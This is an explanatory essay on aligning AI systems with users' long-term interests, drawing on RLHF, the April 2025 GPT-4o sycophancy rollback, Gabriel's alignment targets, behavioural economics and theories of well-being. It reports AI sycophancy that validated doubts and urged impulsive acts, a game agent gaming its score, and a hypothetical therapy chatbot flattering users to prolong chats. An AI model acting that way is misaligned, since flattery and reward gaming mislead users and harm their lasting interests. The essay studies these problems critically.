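# Users' long-term interests as a standard for AI alignment, and the part of psychology and social science

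## What it means to align a system with its users' long-term interests

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want it to, or as it ought to. An alignment criterion is the standard for judging whether it does. In most commercial systems, the criterion is based on what users or raters choose or approve of in the moment, such as a click on a video, a thumbs-up for a chatbot's reply, or a rater's pick of the better of two answers. Researchers in computer science, psychology, economics and philosophy have argued that the criterion should also include users' long-term interests, meaning what is good for them over months or years, whether or not they want it at a given moment.

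Suppose a user has quarrelled with a close friend. She describes the evening to a conversational assistant such as ChatGPT and asks whether she was in the wrong. The assistant could tell her that she had every right to be angry, or it could explain how the evening may have looked to her friend and suggest a phone call. She reads both replies and prefers the first.

Her preference reflects only what she wanted at that moment. She might have picked the second reply had she known that the friend had just lost a job and was hoping she would ring. What she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think is her informed preference. Even that may differ from what is good for her a year later, because she might know all the facts and still refuse to ring out of pride, and be worse off for it. The first reply may have helped to end a friendship worth saving, or it may have done her good if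 the friend had treated her badly for years. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found evidence of a gap between preference and interest: sycophancy, a model's unjustified agreement with or praise of its user, suited people's immediate preferences but left them less willing to repair a conflict.

### How a momentary signal becomes an objective

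Nobody writes an instruction to please people now and neglect them later. The neglect comes in with the data.

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks content for each user, as in a social media feed. It often receives no query from the user (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*), so it has to infer what she wants. In outline, the software gathers candidate items, predicts how likely she is to click on, like or keep watching each one, combines the predictions into a score and ranks the items by score. Her response then becomes training data. Most of these algorithms look for patterns across users, so her clicks also affect what other people see. A click is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If she clicks on something and regrets it ten minutes later, the system still records a success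 unless somebody asks her about it.

Assistants get their objective from preference-based training, which moves a model towards the responses that people rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which follows requests. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers to prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several machine-written replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict which reply a contractor would prefer by giving each one a single score. Finally, the language model wrote replies to some 31,000 prompts without human involvement, the reward model scored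 them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Measured by contractors' preferences, the method worked very well. They preferred the output of a small InstructGPT to that of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

But the reward model can only learn what the contractors could judge. A contractor comparing the two replies about the quarrel sees a stranger's account of an evening and a few paragraphs of advice, and the data don't record whether the friends ever spoke again. Training the system to maximise the score then favours anything that raises it, including warmth and agreement.

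OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, and the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well in the company's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small share of users. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. The company's first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.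 I find it instructive that the tests agreed, because one quickly gathered signal is a poor check on another.

### Six things a system could align with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a paper by a philosopher at DeepMind, gives the standard list of criteria that could replace approval in the moment.

| Target | Gabriel's definition, in short | Applied to the quarrel |
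|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system does what the user tells it to do | It gives a verdict on the account as she wrote it |
| Expressed intentions | It does what the user means | It works out whether she wants a verdict, comfort or advice |
| Revealed preferences | It does what her behaviour suggests she prefers | It takes her side, since she rates such replies higher |
| Informed preferences | It does what she would want if rational and informed | It gives the reply she would pick if she knew the friend's side too |
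| Interest or well-being | It does what is best for her, objectively speaking | It gives the reply that leaves her better off in a year |
| Values | It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It also weighs what she owes her friend |

Gabriel goes through the list in this order because each target has a fault that the next one partly fixes. Systems that follow instructions can follow them too literally. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that understands what people intend avoids this problem, but people intend foolish and harmful things.

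Revealed preferences are attractive because the data exist and welfare economists have studied them for decades. Some of Gabriel's objections to them are technical. Many different sets of goals would explain the same behaviour, so anyone inferring goals from behaviour must assume something about how rational people are, and everyday behaviour shows little about what people want in an emergency. His deeper objection is that even perfectly inferred preferences would be the wrong target. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and people who have had little learn to want less than they otherwise would.

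Informed preferences are the preferences a person would have without errors of fact or reasoning. Nobody can observe them, so somebody has to decide how to correct the person's actual preferences. Gabriel adds Hume's point that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including self-destruction.

Gabriel argues that people disagree less about the core of a person's interests, or well-being, than about what it is rational to want. Health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships appear in most accounts of well-being, whatever theory those accounts rest on. Long-term interests are these interests considered over time, so they raise the same problems. One is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. Stray and colleagues give a hard case in which a recommender can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and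 research links dieting videos to bad outcomes for such people. The question is whether the recommender may, or must, withhold those videos when she asks for them. Another problem is that an action may be in a person's interest without being permissible, and Gabriel gives stealing as an example.

He therefore settles on values as the target, or more exactly on principles that people with different moral views could accept as fairly chosen. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and should not be the target itself.

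In practice, developers mix the targets. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, observed that existing methods rely heavily on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they aligned InstructGPT to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Strictly, a stated preference is what people say they want when asked, and picking one of two finished replies is closer to a revealed preference. Companies now supplement these ratings with written documents. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and stay safe. This approach is near the top of Gabriel's list, with limits. Anthropic's approach is nearer the bottom. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported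 in January that the company had overhauled the "constitution" for its Claude models, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes the text as an account of Claude's values that directly shapes training.

Alignment research has so far used the idea of human interests mostly to justify its standards. One influential standard holds that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and its creators based it on human interests. As Gabriel and colleagues point out, they left "interest" undefined, so the standard gives no guidance when a person's wishes conflict with her long-term health.

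### Why the criterion has to cover a population

Gabriel's definitions mostly concern one person and one agent. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) noted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that alignment research generally has the same focus. This is a reasonable place to start, but a developer has to go beyond the case of one person and one agent.

The same model answers everyone who writes in about a quarrel, so the company that trains it has to choose a general rule for how often, and on what evidence, the model should take the user's side. Among people who send nearly the same message, some are in the wrong, some are the injured party and a few may be in danger from the person they describe. Advising all of them to make peace helps some and endangers others. Personalisation reduces the problem, since a model with a longer history of the user can tell more cases apart, but somebody still has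 to decide how the model should use what it learns.

The raters' preferences also end up governing replies to people quite unlike them, and pooling their ratings tends to favour the majority among them. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This is mildly reassuring about other contractors, but the researchers called for work on broader groups of users.

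Long-term effects are also very hard to detect in a single person. Nobody can observe the same woman over the same year both with and without the assistant, and if she is lonelier by the end of it, the cause may be a move to another city. Comparing groups, ideally formed at random, averages out such accidents but requires many people. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at about 16σ²/δ², where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of individual scores; this gives an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2 and a year of use lowers it by 0.1. Each group then needs 6,400 people. No user would notice a drop that small in herself, but across a hundred million users it would be a serious loss. Even a developer who cared only about individuals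 would therefore have to learn about slow harm from averages, and an average near zero can hide gains for some users and losses for others.

The reply also affects the friend in the quarrel, who never used the app. Such effects on people other than the user are called externalities. Gabriel and colleagues accordingly describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one at another's expense. By this definition, an assistant is misaligned if it keeps users dependent for the developer's profit, or if it serves its user by harming the people around her.

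### From judging answers to living with assistants

In February 2019, Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers who want to teach machines human values by asking people questions need social scientists to help them get good answers, because people have biases, lack expert knowledge and can only reason so far. They defined an aligned answer as the one a person would give without those limitations, which is close to Gabriel's informed preference. They cited news feeds trained on clicks and likes rather than deliberate preferences as an existing case of misalignment.

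"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed experimenting with people now instead of waiting for better machines. In one training method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and the method works only if the judge can tell which one is honest. The paper suggested having people play both debaters as well as the judge. In an informal trial on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the dishonest debater because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell's accompanying post announced that OpenAI was starting this kind of research and hiring full-time social scientists for it. The paper asked for help with studying people as judges. It did not cover how living with these systems for a year affects people, and it set aside groups on the ground that one person was hard enough.

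Work on recommenders took up both matters from about 2020. Stray and colleagues, a team from universities, civil society and companies including Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, gathered values that a recommender might serve and noted that their benefits appear on different time scales. Entertaining content, for example, may satisfy a short-term need, while informative content would bring longer-term benefits. The open problems they listed in 2022 included optimising for long-term outcomes and establishing what effects recommenders cause.

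The focus then moved to assistants, where more is at stake because they write their own content in response to what a person confides. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

### The diagnosis of alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google gave the problem its current name in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026). They use the term to mean a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They trace it to an assumption in RLHF and similar methods that replies people like when they read them will also serve those people, and everyone else, in the long run.

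The paper sorts what the proxy misses into four facets of well-being. In *cognitive capacity*, an assistant saves effort and speeds up work, but long reliance on it may weaken recall, critical thinking and expertise. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their skills gradually eroded. In *social health*, an assistant offers advice and company but may leave people less practised in disagreement and compromise. *Affective well-being* covers emotional states, where quick comfort can turn into dependence. *Identity and agency* covers self-worth and the sense of control over one's life. A chatbot lets people explore who they are without being judged, but people who consult it instead of reflecting for themselves may stop trusting their own judgment. The paper follows each facet from the first conversation to changes in the user and then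 to changes in society.

Denton and colleagues synthesise other people's studies, and the support is uneven because some entries rest on experiments and others on warnings from theorists. They concede that model behaviour is only one cause among several, and that well-designed use can help people over the long run, as when a tutoring system gives students structured support. They ask developers to balance short-term and long-term objectives rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They also ask developers to state openly whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values.

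They also warn that the recommender industry has already tried a version of this solution. After clicks fell out of favour, platforms turned to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, so a person who could not stop scrolling would score very well.

Denton and colleagues' most consequential claim is that long-term studies of users rarely inform the objectives, training data or evaluations that shape a model. Researchers do follow users over months, with diaries and repeated surveys, but such studies are hard to run at scale. It is also hard to attribute an outcome to a particular model behaviour when so much else is going on in a user's life, and the results usually arrive after the developers have finished the model. The paper does not survey company practice, so "rarely" is the judgement of well-placed insiders. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update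 supports the claim for at least one company. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of its process for approving a release. Afterwards it began adding tests for sycophancy, one suspected cause of slow harm, to that process, but these tests do not measure the harm itself.

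## Why momentary choices are a poor guide to lasting interests

Training algorithms on clicks and ratings assumes that people reliably choose what serves them. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption causes much of the gap between what algorithms deliver and what users would prefer on reflection. They doubt that more data will close the gap, because the behaviour it records is itself biased. They also argue that the profit motive doesn't fully explain the gap, since algorithms from governments and non-profit organisations fall short too.

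### How choices mislead

Present bias is a tendency to give the present moment extra weight over every later one. Economists usually write it as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a formula that David Laibson applied to consumers' saving in 1997:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here Uₜ is the value a person puts on her future at time t, and uₜ is how good period t is for her. The factor δ, usually just below 1, represents ordinary impatience and reduces the weight of each period by the same proportion relative to the one before. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything after the present. Suppose another hour of videos gives her 5 units of enjoyment tonight but leaves her 8 units worse off tomorrow because she is tired, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In the morning, both effects are in the future, so the hour is worth 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 and she plans an early night.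 At eleven in the evening, it is worth 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1, so she watches, and the platform logs only this second decision.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the snacks arrived. Many who had picked fruit in advance switched to something less healthy. Morewedge and colleagues describe the same pattern among Netflix users, who fill their watch lists with highbrow films but then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends.

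Habit is a separate problem, because how much people use their phones today partly depends on how much they used them in previous weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for this effect in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones ran an app that logged their screen time. The economists offered a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes a day less.

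People also make errors in affective forecasting, the prediction of their own feelings. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, and compared the forecasts with reports from people who had already been through the decision. The forecasters expected a large and lasting difference, but people who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who had received it. Someone who similarly misjudges how she will feel after an evening online can choose badly without any lapse of self-control.

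People may not act even on a correct forecast of their own behavior. Allcott and colleagues told the paid group about the payments three weeks in advance. Participants correctly predicted that cutting back would lower their later use, so they had a reason to start early and make the paid weeks easier. Yet in those three weeks they cut back only 12% as much as the economists' model predicts for people who act on what they know about their habits.

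Finally, some preferences take shape only when somebody asks for them, and then depend on how the question is put. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Far more of them joined than under the old rule, and many kept the contribution rate that the company had set as the default, which few earlier employees had picked for themselves. An algorithm that learned from such data would mistake the form for the employee's wishes. Morewedge and colleagues give a similar case. If savings come out of future pay rises, people save more, and the software infers that they want to. If savings come out of present income, it infers the opposite. Without a comparison group it has no way of detecting the effect of the set-up. (A recommender can also change what people want over time, which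 is a further problem.)

These faults call for different corrections. With present bias, the choice a person makes in advance is better evidence of her lasting interests than the one she makes on the spot. If she mispredicts how a choice will turn out for her, choosing in advance doesn't help, and her judgment afterwards is better evidence. And if she had no settled preference before she was asked, asking earlier or later may only produce another answer that depends on the wording.

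### A model of a user in two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled the first of these problems mathematically. They assume a platform that wants only what is good for its users but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

The user in the model consists of two decision-makers. The impulsive "system 1" reacts to whatever is on the screen, and the reflective "system 2" looks ahead. Items such as posts or videos arrive one at a time. Each has a value v to system 2, with an average of v̄, and a separate value u to system 1. The user gives up W, the value of spending the same time elsewhere (the outside option), for each item she consumes.

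After each item, the impulsive system acts first. If u is above zero, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. This happens with probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". If u is zero or less, the reflective system decides, and she stays only if she expects to gain from continuing, taking into account the later items she will consume on impulse. Her reflective interest survives each item with probability q, the content's "span". Once that interest runs out, further items are worth nothing to her.

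A session then has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v̄ − W. In the second she has had enough but cannot leave until an item fails to tempt her. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases gives the expected length of the session, which the platform can observe, and her expected welfare, which it can't:

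Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p increases the first quantity and lowers the second.

Suppose Feed A holds a user for 10 items and Feed B holds her for 25, and the time she spends on each item is worth 0.5 to her. In her reflective judgement, each item in Feed A is worth 1.0, so she gains 5 in total. The items in Feed B are worth 0.4 on average, so she loses 2.5. A platform that goes by session length will choose Feed B. In the model, Feed B can be Feed A with more moreishness. She gets the same 10 worthwhile items and then 15 worthless ones, which bring the average down to 0.4. In the table, v̄ = 1.0, W = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and only p changes.

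| Moreishness p | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Feed A) | 10 | 0 | 10 | +5.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | +0.5 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15/16 (Feed B) | 10 | 15 | 25 | −2.5 |

The last row needs a qualification, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user knows what a visit is worth to her on average, so she would never open Feed B. As the platform raises p, her sessions lengthen from 10 items to 20, and then she quits for good. The paper proves that, when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero welfare. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. But a user who underestimates how long she will stay may keep opening Feed B and lose 2.5 on average each time, so the model, if anything, understates the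 harm platforms can do.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform had raised v̄ and q instead of p, she would have stayed longer and been better off, and its records of session length would have looked much the same. Tempting content is often more enjoyable too, so v̄ and p can rise together. Suppose that v̄ climbs from 1.0 to 1.2 as p goes from 0 to 1. Her welfare is then highest at p = 0.5, where it reaches 5.5, slightly above Feed A. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.93, with nearly 24 items and no gain to her. So a platform that removed everything tempting would also make a mistake, though a smaller one.

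Under the paper's general theorem, the most engaging content can differ from the best content in two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold a user's reflective interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. The second can happen even to a user with perfect self-control. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

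All of this assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the person's real ones. That assumption is as much moral as psychological, and a user who enjoys watching impulsively in the evenings might reject it. The model also leaves out habit, because in it what she watches today has no effect on how much she wants to watch tomorrow.

### What it takes to steer an algorithm

A user who understands how her feed works may try to train it by ignoring things she doesn't want to see more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worthwhile for her. In this model, her reflective system determines whether she accepts an item, and her impulsive system determines how long she spends on it. The algorithm maximises the time she spends on items. It estimates what kind of user she is and updates that estimate each time she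 accepts or refuses an item.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs keep her listening longer but distract her. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 1.0 to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 0.8, but the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long. If she accepts every recommendation, the algorithm gets more listening time by recommending the singer. Calm music becomes the algorithm's better choice only if she accepts the singer's songs less than half the time.

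What this costs depends on the other users. If listeners like her are common enough, the algorithm already expects them to refuse the singer, and it offers calm music from the start. If most people prefer the singer, it opens with the singer, and she has to give something up to show that she is different. A refusal costs her 0.8 once and gains her 0.2 at every later step. Writing r(a) for her reward from the tempting item and r(b) for her reward from the better one, Shirali shows that refusing pays only if she looks ahead more than

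r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

steps, which here is 1/0.2 = 5. (The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight she gives to each step relative to the one before.) A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and what she loses by it keeps growing. One with a longer horizon pays a fixed cost at the start and then gets what she wants. If the singer were worth 0.95 to her, she would need to look 20 steps ahead, though she would also have less to gain.

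A small costly signal makes this easier. Suppose the platform adds a button for showing disinterest, which does nothing for the user and costs her a little effort, say 0.1. The button identifies her, so she no longer has to refuse the singer outright. She can accept just under half of the time, which keeps about 0.4 of the 0.8, and pay 0.1 for the click. The general threshold becomes

(r(b) − k·r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

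where c is the cost of the signal and k is the time the better item holds her divided by the time the tempting one does. With k = 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

Shirali extends the argument to chatbots. A therapy chatbot could keep conversations going by validating everything its user says, even if this delayed her progress. She would then have to decide whether to break off a comforting exchange to get better ones later. The model assumes that she knows how much each kind of reply is worth to her and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Research on affective forecasting gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Most uncomfortably, the model implies that users with the shortest horizons, who most need a better feed, are the least likely to give up immediate enjoyment to get one.

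### How large the gap is in practice

Allcott and colleagues' experiment on habit also measured self-control by giving a random 60% of participants a feature for setting daily limits on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Someone whose choices always matched her plans would have no use for these limits, yet 78% set limits that restricted them and kept them until the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

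The 22-minute figure leaves out how each lapse strengthens the habit. Using a model that included both effects, the economists estimated that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade, though most of the alternatives they tried made it larger. Participants were only partly aware of the problem. Those in the control group kept underestimating their future use by about 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use.

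The 31% figure is also an average across people who differ widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A uniform limit would therefore be pointless for some users and far too weak for others.

People can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it, and there is much less evidence that overuse harms them than that it occurs. Paying people to cut back raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of this came from better concentration and less distraction, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant. The brief estimates the welfare loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three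 weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. For comparison, it cites estimates that a single platform may be worth $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to the same public.

The data are also from the spring and summer of 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos became dominant in many feeds. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. So the 31% figure is more useful as evidence that the gap can be large than as an estimate for any platform today.

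The brief also calls a feature addictive if people who use it in the moment would choose in advance to do without it, and merely engaging if they would want to allow themselves more of it. Both kinds increase time on the platform. In the Kleinberg model, addictive features correspond to raising p and engaging ones to raising v̄. The economists call for more research on how to tell them apart.

### Asking people instead of watching them

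One remedy is to ask users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared users' answers with what an algorithm had learned from their behaviour. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each user. One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

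Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and it left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. The ranking succeeded by that measure, but users' answers showed only a slight preference for what it selected. The study doesn't support the claim that people generally dislike what such algorithms show them, since the clear mismatch was confined to politics.

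Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely removed this problem, but added a standard that users had not asked for. The sample was small for this purpose, because the engagement ranking had selected half the tweets in the pool. A larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents that readers would have welcomed.

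Earlier work on Facebook found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. This suggested that in-group bias is a reflex that people correct when they reflect. The Twitter study found the reverse for politics. People may therefore favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the bias.

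Morewedge and colleagues have a more basic objection to replacing behaviour with survey answers. Decades of psychological research show that people often can't explain their preferences. They know they like one dish better than another but can't observe the process that produced the preference, so the reasons they give may be guesses. Their answers may also depend on how a question is put, just as pension choices depend on the default. And an answer given within minutes of reading a tweet is still a momentary judgement, even if it is more careful than a click.

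Stated preferences can still be a better guide than clicks. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared a recommender built around what people actually preferred with one built around what they ideally wanted to prefer. In an experiment with 6,488 people, the second got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent. Both benefits were self-reported, so they share some of the weaknesses of the stated preferences used to build the recommender.

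Users' behaviour and their survey answers go wrong in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. Morewedge and colleagues recommend combining them and examining cases where they disagree. Surveys yield far too little data to rank every item, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose that platforms survey a sample of users after their sessions and plot satisfaction against session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming, and the platform should rely less on engagement. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare this with how long they did. The gap would help it estimate p, but minimising it would be a bad goal, because a user who never opens the app has no gap but also gets no enjoyment from it.

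## What could count as a person's lasting interest

Clicks can mislead a platform about what is good for a user only if her good is determined by something other than her clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues used her reflective preferences as the standard, and Khambatta and colleagues used the preferences people wished they had. Neither choice follows from the data. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have defined a person's lasting interest by what she would want if she knew more, how well her life goes, what a good assistant owes her, and the goals she sets for herself.

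A first-year history student might ask an assistant to write an essay that is due in the morning, as she has done for most of the term. She would rate a finished essay well above an offer to work through her outline, because she has a job and too little sleep, and the essay counts for only a small part of her mark. But if she carries on like this, she may finish the year unable to write an essay herself.

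### What she would want if she knew more

Full-information theories of the good define what is good for a person by her informed preferences. The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986). In his example, a traveller feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what the traveller's fully informed self would want his actual self to want, and answers that he would want him to want clear fluids. Railton asks about wants for the actual self because a person who knew everything would have odd wishes of his own and would never want a map, for example.

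On this view, people can be wrong about their own good without being judged by somebody else's values. The traveller is wrong by his own standards, because he wants to feel better and milk won't help.

The assistant would have to estimate what the student would choose if she could see how her writing was coming along and what her later courses will demand. She would probably choose help with the outline if she hopes to continue in history, but she might take the finished essay and get some sleep if she is about to switch to nursing. Her message would be the same in either case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, treats such estimates as possible in principle, since a system could model people as reasoners with limited time and attention and infer what they would come to want if they thought harder.

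*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more ambitious version, the "coherent extrapolated volition" that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under his proposal, a superintelligence that would shape the whole future should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser, better informed and less confused, and had more time to deliberate. This offers little help in deciding how an AI should respond to a user with an essay due tomorrow. It also depends on people's improved wishes being compatible, which Laukkonen and colleagues decline to assume.

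The main problem with informed preference is that people change in ways that have nothing to do with learning facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values also drift, people deliberately remake them, and preferences adapt to whatever is available. In September the student wanted to become a good writer, but by June, after a year of ready-made essays, she may no longer care. She may have made no error of fact or logic at either time, so correcting her errors can't show which of the two preferences the assistant should serve.

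### How well her life goes

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that satisfying someone's preferences doesn't amount to well-being, however well informed they are. Preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, because people tend to choose what they reasonably expect to do them good. On this view, an assistant should aim at the student's well-being directly and treat her wishes as evidence of it. If she has lost all interest in writing, that loss can still count as bad for her.

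A person's lasting interest is hard to define because there are several rival definitions of well-being. Laukkonen and colleagues sort them into four families: theories of pleasure and happiness, theories of satisfied desire (including informed preference), lists of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and theories based on virtue and the exercise of human capacities. These definitions lead to different conclusions about what is good for the student.

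| What makes a life go well | What follows for the essay |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and freedom from suffering | Write it, unless tonight's relief leads to more misery later |
| Satisfaction with one's life as a whole | Do whatever will leave her more content, which may depend on the degree more than on the skill |
| A list of goods such as knowledge, accomplishment and friendship | Help her write it, because a finished essay adds little to her knowledge |
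| Virtue and the exercise of human capacities | Help her write it, and treat the effort as part of the benefit |
| Capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be | Make sure she can write one, and leave it to her whether she does |
| Basic psychological needs | Build her skill in a way that she has chosen |

Pleasure is the simplest of these, but it's hard to accept as the whole of well-being. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most readers to refuse it. Life satisfaction relies on the person's own judgment of her life, which depends on what she is thinking about when asked. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach partly because people with few options learn to be content with them.

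The last row comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They hold that everyone needs autonomy (making choices that are one's own), competence (mastering a task or field) and relatedness (belonging and connection to others). Unlike a philosopher's list, this is partly an empirical claim, because it would be wrong if people who lacked one of the three did just as well as everyone else.

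Laukkonen and colleagues would not choose one definition of well-being. They suggest that its elements support each other, since virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching goals brings satisfaction and happiness. This may well be true of the student over a whole degree. But when the student writes at midnight, relief and competence call for different replies, and the assistant has to give one. They also note that the trade-offs between these elements vary across cultures, social positions and stages of life. An assistant that aims at well-being therefore needs to rank these elements, but no theory has yet produced a ranking that most people accept.

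### Psychological needs in a relationship with an assistant

One essay written by an AI assistant does a student little harm, but a year of essays from an assistant that remembers her courses and style may do much more. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment research has wrongly treated people's goals as fixed before they start using a system. It defines socioaffective alignment as aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other.

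Kirk and colleagues' argument depends on whether the user perceives a relationship with the system, and little on whether the system feels anything. They take three features from the psychology of human relationships: the two parties affect each other's outcomes, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges influence later ones. They expect users to perceive these features more often as assistants become more personal and carry out more tasks for them.

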